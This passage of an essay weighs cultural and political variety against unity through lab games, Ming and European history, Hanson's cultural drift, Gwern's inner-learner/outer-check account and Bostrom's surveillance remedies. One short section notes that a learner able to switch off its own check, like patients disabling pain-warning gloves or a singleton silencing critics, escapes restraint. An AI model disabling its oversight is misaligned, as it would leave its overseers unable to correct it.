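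Abatayo and colleagues found that players cooled the planet too much, which left the group worse off. In another version, players could also pay to warm the planet again. This led to heavier losses and greater inequality, as players spent money undoing one another's work. When players could do this, larger groups did even worse than pairs. Players overshot because they wanted different things, whereas in the unilateralist's curse actors overshoot because someone misjudges the facts. The players therefore needed a rule about who could act, and pooling their estimates would not have helped.

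### What forty euros can show

Experiments like these are good at identifying causes. Milinski's groups differed in the risk they faced and in little else, so the risk probably explains why some gave more. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains that laboratory groups let researchers separate one cause from another but usually lose some realism.

The game leaves out much of what matters in coordination between governments. The students each stood to lose the same €40, whereas governments face far greater losses, differ enormously in wealth, answer to voters or generals, and can threaten one another. Governments can also sign treaties, offer aid or impose tariffs on countries that refuse to contribute, which the students could not. It is hard to say whether these differences make real coordination easier or harder, so the success rate of five groups in ten is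 not an estimate of humanity's chance of success.

The effect of an uncertain threshold is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the incentives as well as from what the players did. The network experiments are evidence about how contact between people affects what they try, but they contain no traps, so they cannot show that variety saves anyone from ruin. Evidence for that has to come from history, where the stakes were real and nobody controlled the conditions.

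### The treasure fleet

In 1405 the Ming emperor Yongle sent out a fleet under the admiral Zheng He, reportedly with more than 300 ships and nearly 28,000 men. Over seven voyages Zheng He's fleets visited South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. Yongle's successor cancelled the voyages when he took the throne in 1424. The next emperor allowed one more, which ended in 1433, and the court never sent another.

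The court had sensible reasons for its decision. The voyages were expensive, the Mongols threatened the northern frontier, and the fleets mostly followed known trade routes to display the emperor's power and collect tribute. China did not fall into a trap, because private merchants kept trading illegally and the court legalised much of their trade in 1567. But one court had ended state voyages for the whole empire, and a captain who disagreed had no other Chinese ruler to approach.

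Christopher Columbus could seek other sponsors when one refused him. The king of Portugal turned him down in the 1480s, and so at first did the Spanish monarchs, while his brother looked for support in England and France. Spain agreed in 1492. Jared Diamond made this contrast with China famous in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), arguing that an unusual idea had several chances in divided Europe but only one in unified China.

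The Columbus story supports variety less than it seems to. The experts who advised against his voyage were right, because he thought Japan was only about a quarter as far away as it is. His crews would probably have died at sea if an unknown continent had not been in the way. One patron acted against the better judgement of the rest, much as in the unilateralist's curse. Spain grew rich as a result, while most of the population of the Americas died over the following century or so, largely from diseases Europeans had brought. The harm was not local, and the people harmed had no say in the decision.

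### Why Europe stayed divided

The evidence suggests that Europeans did not choose to be divided, so their history gives less reason to think that other civilisations could choose division because they value experiment. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Mark Koyama, Youhong Lin and Tuan-Hwee Sng, 2023) presents a model that divides the map into thousands of small cells, each of which begins as an independent state. Neighbours fight, winners absorb losers, and mountains and other rough terrain make conquest harder.

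In the model, China tended to unite and Europe tended to stay in pieces. The shape of the land was enough to produce this result but not necessary, because the large area of fertile land in northern China produced it even without differences in terrain. A state that held that area could usually conquer its neighbours, and Europe had no equivalent. The model shows that both outcomes could arise without anyone planning them, but it leaves out religion, language and individual rulers, so it cannot show that these made no difference.

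Geography protects variety much less than it once did. Mountains that stopped an army in 1500 do not stop a missile, a virus or a popular idea. If people want separate societies in future, they will probably have to keep them separate on purpose.

They would also have to accept the harms, the worst of which has been war. The sociologist Charles Tilly calculated that the great powers of Europe were fighting one another in more than nine out of ten years of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The Thirty Years' War alone killed perhaps five million people in the Holy Roman Empire, about a fifth of its population.

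Unity had its own drawbacks. Chiu Yu Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) argue in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that the Chinese empire could tax people less, so its population grew faster in peacetime. But when the empire broke down, the collapse spread everywhere, and the population fell much further than Europe's usually did. Unity brought long quiet periods with occasional huge disasters, while division brought constant losses in one place or another, which is close to what the table of ten regions would lead us to expect.

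Europe's arrangement worked as well as it did partly because no European state could destroy the others within hours. Rivalry between nuclear-armed states belongs in the second row of the table.

### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the world is losing the benefits of variety, though nobody decided to give them up. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and related essays, he argues that shared norms improve over time only if there are many different cultures, the less successful ones shrink or disappear, and neither the cultures nor their surroundings change too fast.

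Hanson thinks these conditions held reasonably well a few centuries ago, when the world contained a vast number of peasant cultures, most of them poor. Famine, disease or war could easily ruin a community with harmful habits. Since then, trade, schooling and mass media have merged these cultures into nations, and the nations' elites increasingly into one worldwide culture. Wealth and peace have made bad habits survivable, while activists and changing fashions alter norms faster than ever. With few cultures left and hardly any selection among them, Hanson expects norms to drift, mostly in harmful directions, because there are more ways for a culture to work badly than well.

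A simple model illustrates why the number of cultures matters. In each generation, every culture changes at random, typically getting better or worse by 1 unit, and then all of them copy the best.

| Separate cultures | Average gain per generation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

After 25 generations, ten cultures would have gained nearly 40 units, while a single culture would typically be about 5 units above or below where it began. The figures in the table also suggest that most of the loss comes at the end, since going from a hundred cultures to ten removes 40 percent of the gain and going from ten to one removes the rest. However, this assumes that people can tell which culture is best and copy it, which is seldom true.

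Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. More than half of all countries now have too few births to replace their populations, and he attributes this to norms about education, careers and parenting that spread across the world together. If nothing changes, he expects small, insular groups that have many children, such as the Amish, to eventually replace today's dominant culture. This would be a trap by Kosoy's definition only if the new culture could never achieve most of what the old one might have.

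Hanson accepts that firms, cities and scientific theories still vary and compete as much as ever, and says this is why technology keeps improving. He worries about the norms that nearly everyone in a culture has to share, which one firm or family cannot easily test alone. One objection to this is that people can notice a harmful norm and argue against it, as Popper hoped. But some of them must be far enough outside the norm to see the harm, so even this objection is a reason to want at least some variety, though perhaps less than Hanson does.

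### A slow check on fast learners

The essayist Gwern Branwen gives a more general account of what selection is for in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Many systems combine a quick, clever inner learner that may be pursuing the wrong goal with a slow, wasteful outer check that is hard to game. For example, a company's managers can plan in detail and judge their success by the number of daily users, but if those users never bring in money, the company goes bankrupt.

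A company that learned only from bankruptcies would learn far too slowly, because each one is a single yes-or-no result after perhaps millions of decisions, and nobody can be sure which of them caused it. Bankruptcy is still worth having as an outer check because it does not depend on the managers' own opinion of how they are doing.

Gwern describes an experiment in which thirty artificial players learned capture the flag, a team game. Within each match, players learned from points for small achievements such as picking up a flag. They learned fast because points came often, but a player could score many points and still lose. After each set of matches, the experimenters therefore replaced players who rarely won with altered copies of players who won more. If some players learned a foolish way to score, the population recovered because others had not learned it.

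Gwern thinks pain works similarly in people. Researchers made gloves and socks that warned patients who could not feel pain, such as people with leprosy, when they were about to get hurt. The patients ignored the warnings whenever stopping was inconvenient. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off before doing something dangerous and switched it on again afterwards. This suggests that a check is not much use if the learner it is meant to restrain can turn it off.

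A singleton could be in the position of those patients, because it would have no rivals and might silence its critics. The only outside check left would be the collapse or extinction of the whole civilisation. That check could work only once, because no second population would exist to recover from it.

Gwern's account also gives a reason to doubt Hanson's. Selection requires things that copy themselves accurately, and Gwern argues that cultures do not. They change quickly, borrow from their neighbours and rarely die out, and most large ones have lasted for millennia. Where results come quickly and matter a lot, as in farming, traditional practices are often fairly good. Traditional medicine is mostly useless or harmful, although people have depended on it for just as long. If selection between cultures was always this weak, the world has lost less of it than Hanson fears. But his worry remains,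 because even a weak check can occasionally remove the worst mistakes, and a single worldwide culture would have no such check.

### Bostrom's remedies

Besides stronger policing and global governance, Bostrom considers restricting technology and changing people's motives as ways to make a vulnerable world safer. He has little confidence in either as a general solution, because somebody would eventually develop a forbidden technology and a few destructive people would remain.

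Preventive policing would have to stop nearly every attempt. To show what this could involve, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Computers analyse the recordings and send anything suspicious to a human officer, who decides whether to intervene. Global governance would similarly ensure that no government could start a catastrophic war or refuse to police its own territory.

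Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help a tyranny establish itself. He also says that if a sufficiently bad group captured a world government, political progress might end, since that government might never allow anyone to test an alternative. He considers the possibility of a black ball a reason for these measures, but one that other reasons could outweigh.

A system that can find one person building a weapon in a basement can also find one person planning a protest. Even if it were built for protection, whoever controlled it would have most of what a singleton needs to lock itself in.

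Suppose the chance that a lone actor ruins everything in the next century is 10 percent without the system and 1 percent with it. The system is then worth having only if the chance that somebody permanently captures it is below about one in a thousand each year. That is a demanding standard, given that the Weimar Republic lasted fourteen years. The yearly limit is even stricter if people intend to keep the system for longer than the original danger would have lasted. But if lone actors were nearly certain to destroy civilisation without the system, even a badly guarded one might be better than none.

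Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to letting a small field of researchers decide such questions. They argue that the most influential approach to existential risk, which they associate with Bostrom, rests on moral views that few people share and leads to dangerous proposals. If any loss of a vast technological future counts as a catastrophe, almost any emergency measure can look justified, and governments could misuse that reasoning. This is a good reason to distrust offers to remove a speculative risk by creating a powerful institution, though it does not show that the dangers are unreal.

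### Ways out of the dilemma

Most of the proposals for escaping it try to get the protection without creating one controller who can see and stop everything.

Technical proposals start from the fact that an inspector usually needs to know only one thing. A dog trained to detect explosives reveals whether a suitcase contains a bomb and nothing about the owner's letters. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) discusses how cryptography could do the same with data, so that a computer answers an agreed question without revealing the rest. The weakness is that somebody chooses the question, and a later government could use the same methods to search for banned books.

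A less ambitious approach is to monitor materials instead of people. International inspectors count uranium and plutonium at nuclear facilities, and many companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus. This works as long as a weapon requires scarce materials, so it would fail against Bostrom's bomb made from household items.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for developing defences that nobody has to control, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. If these were good enough, fewer failures would spread, and the world would move back towards the first row of the table, where variety is safe. Air filters also don't become a tool of oppression when the government changes. But such defences are easier to imagine against an ordinary epidemic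 than against nuclear weapons or mirror bacteria.

Other proposals accept that some powerful institution is needed and try to keep it answerable. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the writer David Brin suggests that citizens should be able to watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them. Cremer and Kemp want public deliberation to shape decisions about risk, so that a wide range of people judge which dangers justify which sacrifices. Governments could also divide the controls between rival bodies or make the institution's powers expire unless voters renew them. These safeguards work while rulers follow the rules but are much less useful against rulers already strong enough to ignore them, so they have to prevent capture early on.

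It may also help to separate variety of opinion from variety of action, as Bostrom and colleagues suggested for people facing the unilateralist's curse. For example, everyone can obey a ban on mirror bacteria while some scientists keep arguing that the ban is a mistake. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) point out that small, committed groups of scientists raised the alarm about lead and the ozone layer before larger organisations acted. They also report that groups tend to perform badly when their members' judgements are highly correlated, and that conformity and ordinary market incentives both push people towards agreement. One remedy they mention is to reward people for accurate predictions that most others got wrong. Since nobody would be alive to receive a reward for predicting extinction, such a scheme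 would have to reward forecasts of smaller and earlier signs of trouble.
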